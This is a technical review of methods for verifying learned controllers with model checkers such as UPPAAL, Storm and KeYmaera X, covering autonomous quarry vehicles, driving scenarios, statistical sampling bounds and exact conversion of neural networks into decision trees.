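MCRL uses Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The table has an entry for each combination of a state s and an action a that occurs in the simulations. A state includes the vehicle's position, its current task, any battery alarm and the progress of the other vehicles. An action is either a journey or a task. Q-learning adjusts the entries towards values that satisfy

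q(s, a) = E[R(s, a) + γ maxₐ′ q(s′, a′)],

where E is the expected value, R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count.

Each simulation lasts T time units. If the vehicles finish all their tasks at time C, the decisions in that run receive a reward of (T − C)², so faster runs receive more. Runs that end in a deadlock receive a fixed penalty. MCRL ignores runs that avoid deadlock but are too slow, so it can produce a plan that usually works but sometimes misses the deadline.

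Suppose a loaded truck has 30 minutes left. If it uses crusher C, it usually finishes in 20 minutes, but it needs 35 if another truck is in the way. If it uses crusher D, it always finishes in 25. On-time runs through C earn a reward of (30 − 20)² = 100, late runs don't change the table, and runs through D earn 25. If later rewards count in full, C gets the higher value even with more simulations, although only D always meets the deadline.

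### Checking the restricted model

For the check, each vehicle gets a third automaton, called a conductor, which looks up the current state in the table and permits only the action with the highest value. If the table sends two vehicles to the same crusher, the one with the higher value goes first. The durations and the order in which the conductors act are not fixed, and UPPAAL explores every possibility. In the example, the truck can no longer choose D, and UPPAAL finds the run in which the truck waits at C and finishes after 35 minutes.

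The queries cover four kinds of requirement, shown here in simplified notation:

| Requirement | Query |
|---|---|
| each task takes place at the right stop | `A[] (loading imply at_stone_pile)` |
| tasks happen in the right order | `A[] (unloading imply loading_done)` |
| the vehicle finishes within the time limit | `A[] (all_done imply x <= LIMIT)` |
| the vehicle reacts to an event in time | `battery_low --> (at_charger && x <= LIMIT)` |

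Gu and colleagues say the third query shows that a vehicle always finishes all its tasks in time. As printed, the query also holds for a vehicle that never finishes, because `all_done` never becomes true. The query `A<> (all_done && x <= LIMIT)` would rule this out.

Restricting the model makes the search much smaller. With two options at each of 20 decisions, there are about a million possible sequences of choices, and exhaustive synthesis may have to consider them in combination with every possible duration. The table leaves one option per decision, so only the uncertainty about the surroundings remains. The results from a laptop with 16 GB of memory show the difference:

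| Method | Largest group solved | Time for four vehicles | Covers uncertain durations |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPPAAL Stratego | 2 vehicles | out of memory | yes |
| TAMAA | 4 vehicles | over 5 hours | no |
| MCRL | 6 vehicles, the most tested | about 3 minutes | yes |

With three vehicles, TAMAA was the fastest, although it solves an easier problem. MCRL's computing time grew almost linearly from two to six vehicles.

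Learning lacks the completeness of exhaustive synthesis, which shows that no strategy exists in the model if it finishes without finding one. When a learned table fails its check, a better table may still exist, and the engineer has to repeat the learning with more simulations or a different reward.

### MoCReL and its failures

*Correctness-guaranteed strategy synthesis and compression for multi-agent autonomous systems* (Gu, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) presents a successor called MoCReL, which automates this cycle inside UPPAAL Stratego. MoCReL learns a table, checks whether the vehicles always reach their goal (an `A<>` property), and increases the number of simulations if the check fails. It also handles tasks that two vehicles do together, such as a wheel loader filling a truck.

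MoCReL found a verified plan in 41 of 50 test cases. The table shows some of these cases, and its last column gives the size of the learned table before and after compression.

| Vehicles | Crushers | Task durations | Simulated runs | Time to learn the plan | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | variable | 200 | 14 s | 0.08 → 0.02 MB |
| 6 | 2 | variable | 5,000 | 13 min | 5.6 → 0.03 MB |
| 6 | 2 | variable | 2,000 | 65 min | 27 → 0.13 MB |
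| 4 | 6 | fixed | 5,000 | 28 min | 103 → 0.05 MB |
| 3 | 3 | variable | 100,000 | 4.8 h | 1.4 → 0.6 MB |
| 4 | 5 | variable | 100,000 | 15 min | 121 MB, check failed |

The number of vehicles does not reliably predict how difficult a case is. One case with three vehicles took ten times as long as a case with four vehicles and twice as many crushers. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the variable durations, which allow the vehicles' actions to overlap in many more ways.

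The exhaustive check can find failures that simulation misses, as the failed case in the last row shows. Statistical model checking put the probability of reaching the goal above 97%, even for tables learned from only 100 to 500 runs. The result was the same in all ten repetitions, so perhaps every simulated run succeeded and 97% was the highest figure the sample could support. Yet the exhaustive check found a counterexample to a table learned from 100,000 runs.

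Gu and colleagues attribute such failures to random simulations rarely reaching the goal. In this case, the high success rate suggests that the simulations instead rarely encountered the failures. If so, running more random simulations is an inefficient remedy. They propose using the counterexamples to improve the learning but had not yet done so.

### Compressing the table without losing the proof

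A learned table contains many states that the vehicles visited during learning but never reach under the final plan. During MoCReL's check, whenever UPPAAL reaches a state in which a vehicle has several options, it looks up the best action in the table and marks that entry. If the check succeeds, MoCReL deletes all unmarked entries. In one case with six vehicles, this left fewer than 50 of almost 78,000 rows. In the best case, a table shrank from 103 MB to 0.05 MB.

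The proof that the smaller table is still correct works by contradiction. Suppose the vehicles could fail to reach the goal with it. Some run would then enter a loop, get stuck or wait forever before reaching the goal. But the smaller table contains every choice that UPPAAL used, so it produces exactly the same runs as the original table. UPPAAL has already explored all of those runs and would have reported the failure. Gu and colleagues also report positive check results for all the compressed tables.

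Unlike safe pruning, this compression changes no decisions as long as the vehicles behave as modelled. If loading takes 6 minutes when the model allows at most 5, the trucks may reach a combination of positions and tasks for which the compressed table has no entry. The original table might have had an entry, but the check would not have covered it.

The tables also contain no clock values. A truck gets the same instruction whether it has been waiting for one minute or ten, so MoCReL cannot find a plan that depends on how long a truck has waited. Including clock values would make the tables infinitely long unless each entry covered a range of them, as UPPAAL's zones do.

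### CommonUppRoad

The quarry models treat a journey as a single step. *CommonUppRoad* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) models the driving itself by connecting UPPAAL to CommonRoad, an open-source toolset with almost 4,000 traffic scenarios taken from real driving. The program converts roads, fixed obstacles and the goal into constants, which add no states to the model, and converts moving vehicles into automata. Two functions test whether the controlled car has hit something or left the road.

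UPPAAL first computes a permissive safe strategy by exhaustive search:

`strategy safe = control: A[] !collide() && !offroad()`

A plan learned within this strategy is safe in the model, but it may not reach the goal in every run, so reaching the goal needs a separate `A<>` check. Finally, simulation produces trajectories that CommonRoad can display, but these are samples, so a dangerous trajectory could be missing from the animation.

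Gu and colleagues tested ten scenarios, including intersections. Computing the safe strategy took 0.05 to 29 seconds, and learning took 1 to 25 seconds. These short times depend on a limit of ten time units per run and on starting positions close to the goal. Gu and colleagues say the plans reach their goals, but they list no `A<>` check for these scenarios.

For longer journeys, the time to compute the safe strategy grew exponentially with the number of time steps, while learning time grew linearly. An engineer can instead skip the safe strategy, learn a plan without its restrictions, and then check the plan for both safety and arrival, as in MoCReL. The published times for this approach are shorter, but they include only the final, successful round. With the failed rounds included, the approach can take longer than the exhaustive search.

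CommonUppRoad can also export a learned strategy as a decision tree. UPPAAL stores a separate tree for each action, whose leaves give the action's value in a region of the state space. The conversion program sorts the leaves of all these trees from the highest value to the lowest, then assigns each leaf's action to whatever part of its region is still free. The finished tree chooses the same action as the strategy in every state, so the conversion does not weaken any proof. A greater concern is that the car in this first version could turn at only two speeds, which does not match CommonRoad's own vehicle model.

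### Sensor readings and rewards

*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) refines the steering and examines another gap. The exhaustive search uses only the positions that the controller reads at fixed intervals, rounded to a fixed number of decimal places, so the car could hit something between two readings, much as the drone left its corridor between decisions.

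Gu therefore simulated the continuous motion 100 times under a safe strategy for each of three settings. With one decimal place, or with two time units between readings, the car sometimes came closer to an obstacle than a chosen warning distance. With four decimal places and one time unit between readings, it never did. These results do not refute the strategy's proof, which covers only collisions, defined in the model as distances below a third of the warning distance. However, they show that the car's real distance from obstacles depends on details that the search leaves out. Even 100 good runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

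Gu also recommends quick checks before learning starts. One of them, `E<> !collide() && !offroad() && goal()`, is meant to check whether the car can reach its goal safely, but it only requires the car to be clear of obstacles and on the road when it arrives. A run in which the car passed through another car on the way would satisfy it, unless the model ends runs at a collision.

Model checking can also help with the rewards. Gu describes them with an automaton that reduces the reward when the car gets too close to an obstacle, moves away from its goal or turns too sharply. UPPAAL can then check, for instance, that the reward for progress never outweighs the penalty for dangerous driving. With an ordinary reward function and no safe strategy, learning took 500 runs and 311 seconds. The reward automaton reduced this to 20 runs and 15 seconds. Combining a safe strategy with the ordinary reward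 function worked about as well, but computing that strategy took another 35 seconds.

### Testing the controllers below the plan

A quarry plan may send a truck to a crusher, but a lower-level controller has to steer it there. MCRL assumes that this controller avoids moving obstacles, and the plan's proof relies on the travelling times in the model. In *Model-Based Policy Synthesis and Test-Case Generation for Autonomous Systems*, Gu and Enoiu test such controllers because they consider a full proof extremely difficult, given the vehicles' nonlinear motion.

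Each test is a reference trajectory, a series of points the truck should follow. Gu and Enoiu generate the tests by adding speeds and turning angles to the plan's model and using Q-learning to choose these speeds and angles. UPPAAL then checks that the detailed movements start and end together with the journeys in the plan, and that the vehicles still always complete their mission. The tests therefore follow the plan and cover all of its paths.

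The controller under test was a Java program that steers a simulated truck. A fault is a point where the truck strays too far from the trajectory and does not return in time.

| Time between points | Time to generate ten tests | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 s | 1 |
| 5 | 4.2 s | 2 |
| 1 | 26.4 s | 11 |

The controller tended to fail when the direction changed sharply. The coarsest tests covered every path in the plan, as the finest did, but revealed only one of these faults. Path coverage can miss faults because each path allows countless combinations of speed and steering, and the tests contain only some of them. Part of the increase in faults found with finer tests may come from counting the same weakness at several points.

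A truck that leaves its trajectory may arrive later than the plan's model allows or hit an obstacle that the planned route avoids. The proof about the plan covers neither case, so an engineer would have to either fix the controller or allow longer travel times and wider margins in the model, and then check the plan again.

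## Running the neural network inside the model checker

The trees and tables in the earlier sections are simple enough for a model checker to process directly. The checker can instead call the original network each time the controller must decide. The result then applies to the network's own decisions, so there is no need to compare extracted rules with the network. But the checker treats the network as a black box, so the result covers only the states in which the checker has called it.

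Bernardeschi, Cococcioni and Pagani (2026) take this approach in *Validation of Neural Network-Based Controllers in Closed Loop Systems with UPPAAL SMC*, using UPPAAL's statistical model checker. They connect UPPAAL to Python so that stochastic timed automata can run networks built with PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. UPPAAL then estimates probabilities from random simulations of the closed loop in a variety of operating scenarios, so its results are not proofs.

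### Calling a network from a timed automaton

UPPAAL has a general way to call outside code. As UPPAAL's *External Functions* explains, a model can import a compiled library and use its functions. An engineer could put a network for the water tank into such a library. Each control period would then have four steps:

1. The controller automaton passes the level to the library as a floating-point number.
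2. The library runs the network on it and returns 1 for "pump on" or 0 for "pump off".
3. The automaton switches the pump accordingly.
4. The simulation runs the tank for five seconds, until the next reading.

The model and the library can exchange only simple types, mainly numbers, truth values and one-dimensional arrays. Mistakes in the library can go unnoticed, so the manual recommends testing it separately. In the manual's example, a function that returns square roots as integers gives −2,147,483,648 for the square root of −4.

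*Integrating Tools* (Nyman, Jensen and colleagues, 2018), which introduced this feature, requires the functions to be stateless and deterministic, so the same input must always give the same output. A network that remembers earlier readings breaks this rule unless the model stores the network's memory and passes it back at every call. A network that uses dropout, which switches off neurons at random, also breaks the rule if it is left in training mode. If the controller is supposed to choose at random, the library can return the probabilities and the automaton can make the draw.

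Statistical queries also allow more realistic motion than the exhaustive braking model, because their clocks can run at any rate. The braking car's distance and speed can be two clocks with the rates `d' == -v` and `v' == -5`. *Statistical model checking of a dynamic vehicle platoon* (Bernardeschi, Fagiolini and colleagues, 2026) models a line of vehicles in this way, including wheel slip on surfaces from dry asphalt to ice. The vehicles follow a fixed control formula and contain no neural network.

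If a separate program simulates the plant, UPPAAL receives the plant's state only at the end of each simulated step. Nyman and colleagues point out that a simulation cannot detect exactly when a value crosses a threshold. A short violation within a step can therefore go undetected, like the drone's excursion between two decisions.

### Queries about probabilities

The same UPPAAL model can have several interpretations. According to *UPPAAi* (2026), a paper on connecting UPPAAL to language models, they differ in how they resolve nondeterminism. An exhaustive query about the braking car covers every brake delay from 0 to 1 second, while a statistical query draws one delay at random in each run. Nyman and colleagues explain that UPPAAL draws bounded delays uniformly between the shortest and longest values. If several automata are waiting, the one with the shortest delay moves first. If a delay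 has no upper limit, UPPAAL draws it from an exponential distribution whose rate the engineer chooses.

Two queries for the water tank could be:

- `Pr[<=3600](<> level >= 100)`: how likely is the tank to overflow within an hour?
- `E[<=3600; 1000](max: level)`: what is the average of the highest levels reached in 1,000 one-hour runs?

Suppose the controller is the network from the first section, which wrongly leaves the pump on between 95 and 96 cm. The level rises in steps of 10 cm and falls in steps of 5 cm, so a run reaches the faulty range exactly when it starts no more than 1 cm above a multiple of 5. If the starting levels are spread evenly from 0 to 90 cm, the first query would give an overflow probability of about 20%. Twenty runs would have a 99% chance of including at least one overflow.

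Researchers had already put a neural network into UPPAAL in 2005, to check the speed and stability of its training. They modelled each neuron of a tiny network as a timed automaton and had the network learn XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An extra automaton entered a location named "Fail" if the network had not permanently learned the function within 5,000 time units, and UPPAAL proved that this location was unreachable. Today's approach checks how an already trained network behaves in a closed loop, and it keeps the neurons outside the model.

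### How many runs are enough

Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs that is sufficient whatever the true probability is. To estimate a probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, it requires

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.01 at 95% confidence, n is ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,445 runs. Raising the confidence to 99% increases this only to 26,492, but reducing the error to 0.001 at 95% confidence takes 1.8 million runs. The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of states, which affect only how long each run takes. If a one-hour run of the tank has 720 decisions and each call to the network takes a millisecond, 18,445 runs need 3.7 hours of network time.

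Engineers who only want to show that failures are uncommon need fewer runs. If a controller fails in 1% of runs, the probability of seeing no failure in 299 runs is 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. Engineers who see no failure in 299 runs can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. In general, after n runs without a failure, they can conclude with the same confidence that the rate is below roughly 3/n.

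*Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zarei, Wang and Pajic, 2020) uses Clopper–Pearson bounds, which include this calculation as a special case. These bounds are tighter than Hoeffding's because they are specific to yes-or-no outcomes. If none of the 18,445 runs fails, the Clopper–Pearson bound puts the failure rate below 0.017%, while Hoeffding's inequality only puts it below 1%.

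Running the controller 299 or even 18,445 times is not enough to rule out a rare failure. If it fails once in 100,000 runs, there is a 99.7% chance that 299 runs contain no failure, and an 83% chance that 18,445 runs contain none. A fleet of cars that makes 100,000 trips a day would still have about one failure every day. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a failure, and the rate could still be one in a million.

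The confidence level also assumes that the engineer runs the test only once. A network that fails in 1% of runs has a 5% chance of passing the 299-run test. If an engineer trains 14 such networks and tests each one, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. Methods that retrain until a statistical check succeeds therefore need a stricter test or a fresh test at the end.

The estimate also holds only up to the query's time limit. As with the one-step check of the building controller, small risks add up over longer runs.

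### The assumed distribution of situations

A statistical result also depends on how often each situation occurs in the model. The 25 m braking rule shows how much this matters. Assume that all starting distances from 100 to 200 m are equally likely and that the model tracks the car's motion exactly:

| Brake delay | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| evenly spread from 0 to 0.4 s | 0% |
| evenly spread from 0 to 1 s | 12.5% |
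| always 1 s | 50% |

UPPAAL would use the middle row by default, because it draws bounded delays uniformly. If the real brakes usually take almost the full second, the estimate is far too low, and more runs would make it more precise without correcting the error. The exhaustive query `A[] d > 0` does not depend on how the delays are distributed, and it fails if any permitted delay leads to a crash.

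A poorly chosen distribution can hide a fault completely. If every run of the water tank starts at 52 cm, the readings rise to 92 cm and then cycle through 87, 97 and 92 cm. The network never receives a reading between 95 and 96 cm, so no number of runs would reveal an overflow.

Zarei and colleagues draw the starting states of their systems from normal distributions. For Mountain Car, their paper mentions two distributions, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.42 for the starting position. They use the wider one for the property they check. The two would generally give different probabilities for the same network.

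Their method tests whether a probability is above or below a threshold, rather than estimating it, and keeps adding runs until the answer is clear enough. This took about 160 runs on average in the hardest cases and fewer than ten in the easiest. One of their controllers moves a simulated two-legged robot and has two layers of 400 neurons, which they considered too large for exhaustive tools such as *Verisig*. Each test on this robot took less than a second.

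From their Mountain Car results, Zarei and colleagues conclude that the car has at least a 90% chance of reaching the hilltop within 10 seconds. But the answers in their results table are consistent with one another only if "true" means that the probability is below the threshold. On that reading, the chance is between 60% and 90%.

### Racetrack

*Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to Racetrack, a standard planning problem. A car has to drive across a grid from start to goal in as few steps as possible without hitting a wall. At each step, the controller can change the car's speed in each direction, but the change may randomly fail to take effect.

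Racetrack is a Markov decision process, so its random events have known probabilities. Once a network chooses all the actions, only the random events remain, and the model becomes a Markov chain. The statistical model checker *modes* simulates this chain and calls the network at every step. Its memory use does not depend on the number of states, but Gros and colleagues warn that the number of runs may become very large when the event being checked is rare.

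An estimate of the crash probability does not show whether better decisions would lower it. Suppose a car in a corridor one cell wide moves three cells per step, with a wall five cells ahead, and each attempt to slow down by one cell per step fails with a probability of 10%. Even if the network brakes at every step, the car crashes with a probability of about 20%, and no other choice would be safer. Gros and colleagues therefore also remove the network and use an exhaustive checker to compute the best achievable result for the original decision process. The gap between this result and the network's result shows how far the network falls short of the best possible decisions. The exhaustive check needs the full state space, so this comparison works only on maps of moderate size.

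Gros and colleagues found networks that were highly unsafe, although the usual measures of learning performance did not show this. Their heat maps show where on the track a network is unsafe. A network that always crashes from five of 100 starting cells and never from the others still has an average success rate of 95%. Estimating the success rate separately for each cell reveals the five, but at 18,445 runs per cell, the map takes 1.8 million runs.

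The estimates describe the actual network, but only in Racetrack, which leaves out most of what makes driving difficult. It has no other traffic, the weather never changes, and the car knows its exact position and speed.

### Querying the network in every reachable state

If the environment has finitely many states, a tool can call the network in each state that the closed loop can reach and leave nothing to sampling. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, do this for networks that choose their actions at random. Their method starts in the initial state, asks the network for the probability of each action, adds every state that an action with a non-zero probability can lead to, and repeats this for the new states. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

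P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(s, a, s′),

where π(a | s) is the network's probability of choosing action a, and T(s, a, s′) is the environment's probability of moving to s′ after that action.

In their example, the network in state A chooses "up" with probability 0.3 and "down" with 0.7. "Up" leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with 0.8, while "down" leads to C with 0.4 and to D with 0.6. The chain therefore moves from A to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, to C with 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52, and to D with 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The probabilistic model checker Storm then calculates the probability of the event being checked from the complete chain.

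Two of the benchmarks are simplified Atari games. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road, and in Crazy Climber, a climber has to avoid falling objects. In another benchmark, Avoidance, an agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles. The last column gives the result if the controller always takes the network's most likely action, as assumed in the earlier tool COOL-MC.

| Benchmark | Event | States | Time | Probability | Most likely action only |
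|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | the chicken gets across | 496 | 11 s | 70% | 70% |
| Crazy Climber | a collision at any time | 40,960 | 1,313 s | 100% | 0% |
| Avoidance | a collision within 100 steps | 15,625 | 1,325 s | 84% | 84% |

In Crazy Climber, the same weights give a controller that never collides or one that is certain to collide eventually, depending on how the program uses the network's output. An engineer who checks the version without random choices must also deploy that version. The 100% figure doesn't show how soon a collision happens, because even a tiny risk at each step makes a collision certain over unlimited time. With a risk of 0.1% per step, the chance of a collision within 100 steps would be only about 10%. A query with a time limit, like the one for Avoidance, is therefore more informative here.

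Unlike sampling, this method includes every failure the model allows, however rare. The exact percentages still depend on the probabilities assumed for the environment. Whether a failure is possible depends only on which transitions have a non-zero probability, so that result is less sensitive to modelling errors.

The method works for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. In these tests, Crazy Climber took 32 milliseconds per state and Avoidance took 85, even though the Crazy Climber network had 1,024 neurons per layer and the Avoidance network had 64. Avoidance has far more transitions per state, which probably explains the difference.

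The number of states is the main obstacle, because almost all the time goes into building the chain rather than the final calculation in Storm. At the measured speeds, a controller with four sensors and 100 million combinations of readings would take 37 to 98 days if every combination were reachable, and the chain might not fit into memory. Choosing actions probabilistically increases the number of states. In all three benchmarks, the chain had as many states as the environment without any controller, presumably because the network gave nearly every action some probability. When the controller always took the most likely action, the chain for Avoidance shrank from 15,625 states to 625 and took 1.5 seconds.

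Gross and Spieker also require a network without memory and an environment with discrete states and actions. Discrete states would be realistic for the water tank if the sensor reported only whole centimetres. The tool could then call the network for every possible reading, and it would find the fault at 95 and 96 cm. If the sensor reported finer values and the network failed only between 95.2 and 95.8 cm, calls at whole centimetres would miss the fault. Ruling out such faults would require a method that covers ranges of inputs, as the proofs over continuous states in the next section do.

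## When a proof about the rules holds for the network

Suppose an engineer extracted the braking rule in the UPPAAL example from a network that brakes only at 24 m or less, while the rule brakes at 30 m or less. They differ only between 24 and 30 m, so they agree on 97% of distances from 0 to 200 m. UPPAAL has proved that the car never reaches the obstacle under the rule, but the car can reach it under the network. At a reading of 24.5 m, the network keeps cruising, and it brakes at the next reading, 14.5 m. If the brakes take the full second to respond, the car has 4.5 m left but needs 10 m to stop.

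The disagreement matters in far more than 3% of runs. The car covers 10 m between readings, so the rule always first commands the brakes at a reading between 20 and 30 m. If the starting distances are evenly spread, that reading is above 24 m in 60% of runs. In those runs, the network would keep cruising at that reading, and with a full one-second delay the car would always crash.

Deploying the rule instead of the network would solve the problem. An engineer who wants to keep the network needs a stronger link between it and the rule than high fidelity.

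### The condition for transfer

Let π be the network, π̂ the rules, and R the set of all states in which the plant can be at a control decision when the rules are in control. A proof about the rules and the plant model also holds for the network and the same plant model if

π(s) = π̂(s) for every s ∈ R.

The proof is by induction over the decisions. Both closed loops can start in the same states. Suppose a run is possible in both loops up to some decision. The closed loop with the rules reaches the state at that decision, so the state belongs to R, and the network and the rules choose the same action. The plant then has the same possible responses in both loops, and each response leads to the same state at the next decision. The two closed loops therefore have exactly the same runs and share every property of those runs, including liveness properties and probabilities of failure.

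The argument assumes that both controllers act on the current state alone. If the network has memory, the state has to include it.

The engineer needs to know R, the set of reachable states, only for the system controlled by the rules, and a model checker has already explored those states during the proof. An over-approximation of R also works, although the network then has to agree with the rules in more states than necessary. Disagreements outside R don't invalidate the proof. For instance, if the water tank starts at exactly 52 cm, its readings never fall into the range where the network wrongly leaves the pump on, so the proof about the rule holds for the faulty network from that one starting level.

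With an extracted decision tree, the engineer can check the condition leaf by leaf. Each leaf covers a box of states and gives one action, so a verifier for neural networks can search the part of the box inside R for a state in which the network acts differently. For the leaf "30 m or less: brake", the verifier would return a distance, such as 27 m, at which the network does not brake. Each search is open-loop and concerns a single decision.

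The same condition applies when engineers replace a table with a network. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, takes its turning advice from look-up tables of more than 2 GB, too large for older aircraft computers. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) study a replacement made of 45 networks that need about 3 MB. The networks only approximate the tables, so a safety proof about the tables would not cover the networks without a proof that the two agree.

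### Actions that differ slightly

Many controllers output a number, such as a steering angle. A tree has finitely many leaves and can output only finitely many values if each leaf holds a constant, so it will rarely match such a network exactly. A proved limit on the difference can take the place of exact agreement. If

|π(s) − π̂(s)| ≤ δ,

the engineer adds a disturbance w to the model, so that the plant receives π̂(s) + w, where w can take any value from −δ to δ at each decision. If the model is safe for every choice of w, it is also safe with the network, because each of the network's actions corresponds to some permitted w. The limit has to hold in every state that the disturbed model can reach, and these usually include states outside R.

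For example, a rule and a network may both brake at 30 m, but the rule commands a deceleration of 5 m/s² and the network commands anything from 4.8 to 5.2 m/s². At 4.8 m/s², the car needs 10.4 m to stop. In the worst case, only slightly more than 10 m remain when the brakes engage, so the check fails. If both controllers brake at 31 m, more than 11 m remain and the check succeeds.

Test data cannot establish δ, because the largest difference may occur at a state that was not tested. The method also does not help when the controller chooses between "brake" and "cruise", because a disturbance large enough to change one into the other would make the model unsafe.

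### Why a high agreement rate proves little

Let the rules control the plant for T decisions, and let p be the average probability that the network would have chosen a different action. Until the first disagreement, the two closed loops behave identically if the plant responds in the same way. The probability of at least one disagreement is no greater than the sum of the probabilities at the individual decisions. Therefore

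P(the loops part within T decisions) ≤ Tp.

If the rules never fail, Tp also limits the probability that the network fails within T decisions.

For p = 1% and T = 200, the limit is 200%, which gives no information. The true probability that a run contains a disagreement could be as low as 1%, if all the disagreements fall in one run out of a hundred, or as high as 100%, if every run contains two. If disagreements were independent, it would be 87%. In the braking example, 60% of runs contain one disagreement and the others none. Over 20 decisions, p is 3% and the limit Tp is 60%, exactly the share of runs in which the controllers disagree.

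To bring the limit down to 1% over 200 decisions, p must be at most 0.005%, or one disagreement in 20,000 decisions. Published trees disagree with their networks far more often. Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees matched their networks in 97.9% of decisions, and at that rate Tp exceeds 100% after 48 decisions.

The formula also holds if the network is in control during the measurement, because the two loops are identical up to the first disagreement. It does not hold if the engineer measures p on states chosen another way, such as at evenly spaced distances.

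Counting the runs in which the network and the rules differ is more informative than counting the individual decisions on which they differ. An engineer can let the rules control the system, query the network at every step, and record whether its output ever differed from theirs during the run. As with failures, 299 independent runs without a difference put the probability of a run containing one below 1% with 95% confidence.

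### Converting a network into a tree exactly

An exact conversion satisfies the transfer condition in every state. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) describes one for ReLU networks that choose from a fixed list of actions. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between these two modes, the network's outputs are linear functions of its inputs.

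Their example has inputs x₀ and x₁, one hidden neuron and three possible actions. The neuron outputs z = max(x₁, 0). The scores of the three actions are 0.001, 0 and z, and the controller takes the action with the highest score. The conversion works as follows:

1. The neuron is off if x₁ ≤ 0 and on otherwise, so the tree first compares x₁ with 0.
2. If the neuron is off, the scores are 0.001, 0 and 0. Action 1 always wins, so this branch ends in a leaf.
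3. If the neuron is on, the scores are 0.001, 0 and x₁. The tree compares x₁ with 0.001 and selects action 1 up to that value and action 3 above it.

The finished tree has two comparisons and three leaves. Action 2 doesn't appear because the network never chooses it.

For a larger network, the algorithm goes through the neurons one at a time. Before each split, it uses linear programming to check whether any input can reach each side, and it leaves out branches that none can reach. Chang and colleagues prove that the finished tree chooses the same action as the network for every input.

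Such a tree is harder to read than most extracted trees, because its comparisons use weighted sums of all the inputs. It can also be large. For a network with n inputs, A actions and Nₗ neurons in hidden layer l, the number of nodes grows at most in proportion to

2ᴬ × ∏ₗ (Nₗⁿ / n!).

With two hidden layers, doubling the number of neurons in each layer multiplies this limit by 16 for Mountain Car, which has two inputs, and by 256 for cart-pole, which has four. Chang and colleagues converted each of their test networks in less than a minute, but the networks were small. One for Mountain Car had two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, and one for cart-pole had two hidden layers of 8 each.

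One proposal is to verify the tree and run the network. In a check that encloses the reachable states in boxes at each step, using the tree was up to 21 times as fast as using the network for Mountain Car over 200 steps, and up to twice as fast for cart-pole over 25 steps. The speedup grew with the number of layers in the network.

The conversion does not make the plant easier to analyse. When Chang and colleagues put a whole Mountain Car run into a single formula, checking even a network with one hidden neuron took more than 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours) for runs longer than 38 steps. Checking its three-leaf tree took that long for runs longer than 64 steps. For cart-pole, checking did not get past ten steps with either the networks or the trees.

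### Keeping the network within proved limits

A network doesn't have to match one particular set of rules if it always chooses an action allowed by a permissive safe strategy, such as one from UPPAAL Stratego. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer apply the same idea to continuous motion in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, with a method called VerSAILLE. They call the permissive strategy a control envelope and prove it safe in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions.

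The proof of the envelope includes an invariant, a set I of states that the plant never leaves as long as the controller takes permitted actions. If σ(s) is the set of actions permitted in state s, the condition for the network is

π(s) ∈ σ(s) for every s ∈ I.

The induction is much the same as before. The plant starts in I, and the network chooses a permitted action, so the plant is still in I at the next decision. Every run with the network is therefore a run that the envelope allows, and the safety proof covers it for unlimited time. But a car that meets the condition may never arrive, as with the cruise controller that only braked.

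Each check of the condition covers a single decision, so errors do not build up from one control period to the next. But the formulas contain terms such as the square of the speed, and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore approximate the curved boundaries with straight ones and check any remaining counterexamples exactly. For a network that gives pilots climb and descent advice, they proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and listed the unsafe regions in others.

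### Highway driving in KeYmaera X

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies this method to a car on a highway. The physical model contains the controlled car and one other car, either in front of it or behind it, on a straight lane. Both move according to x′ = v and v′ = a, so the proof also covers the motion between decisions. The other car can change its acceleration at any time, within the limits of its engine and brakes. The controlled car reads the situation at irregular intervals of at most T seconds.

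When the controlled car is behind, the main idea is to compare where the two cars would stop. Let b be the deceleration that the controlled car can always achieve and B the strongest braking of the car ahead. If x and v are the controlled car's position and speed, y and w those of the car ahead, and L the length of a car, the invariant requires the current distance to be at least L and

x + v²/(2b) + L < y + w²/(2B).

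The car may brake in any state that satisfies the invariant. It may keep its speed only if it could still stop in time by braking at the next reading, so vT is added to the left-hand side. Accelerating requires a larger addition, because the car travels further before the next reading and then brakes from a higher speed.

For example, suppose two 5 m long cars are driving at 20 m/s, readings are up to 1 s apart, and both cars can brake and accelerate at 5 m/s². The distance between the cars' positions, which includes one car length, must then exceed 5 m for braking, 25 m for keeping speed and 50 m for accelerating. If the controlled car can rely on braking at only 3 m/s² while the car ahead can still brake at 5 m/s², keeping speed requires 52 m.

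KeYmaera X proved the envelope safe with symbols instead of fixed numbers, so the proof holds for every choice of reaction time, car length and braking power that satisfies a few basic conditions. The complete argument combines proofs, a computation and assumptions:

| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| A controller that takes only permitted actions never hits the other car | proved in KeYmaera X |
| The condition on the network's three outputs is enough to ensure this | proved in KeYmaera X |
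| In every state of the invariant, the network chooses a permitted action | checked by the network verifier NCubeV |
| The software converts each output into the right acceleration and tracks the time correctly | assumed |
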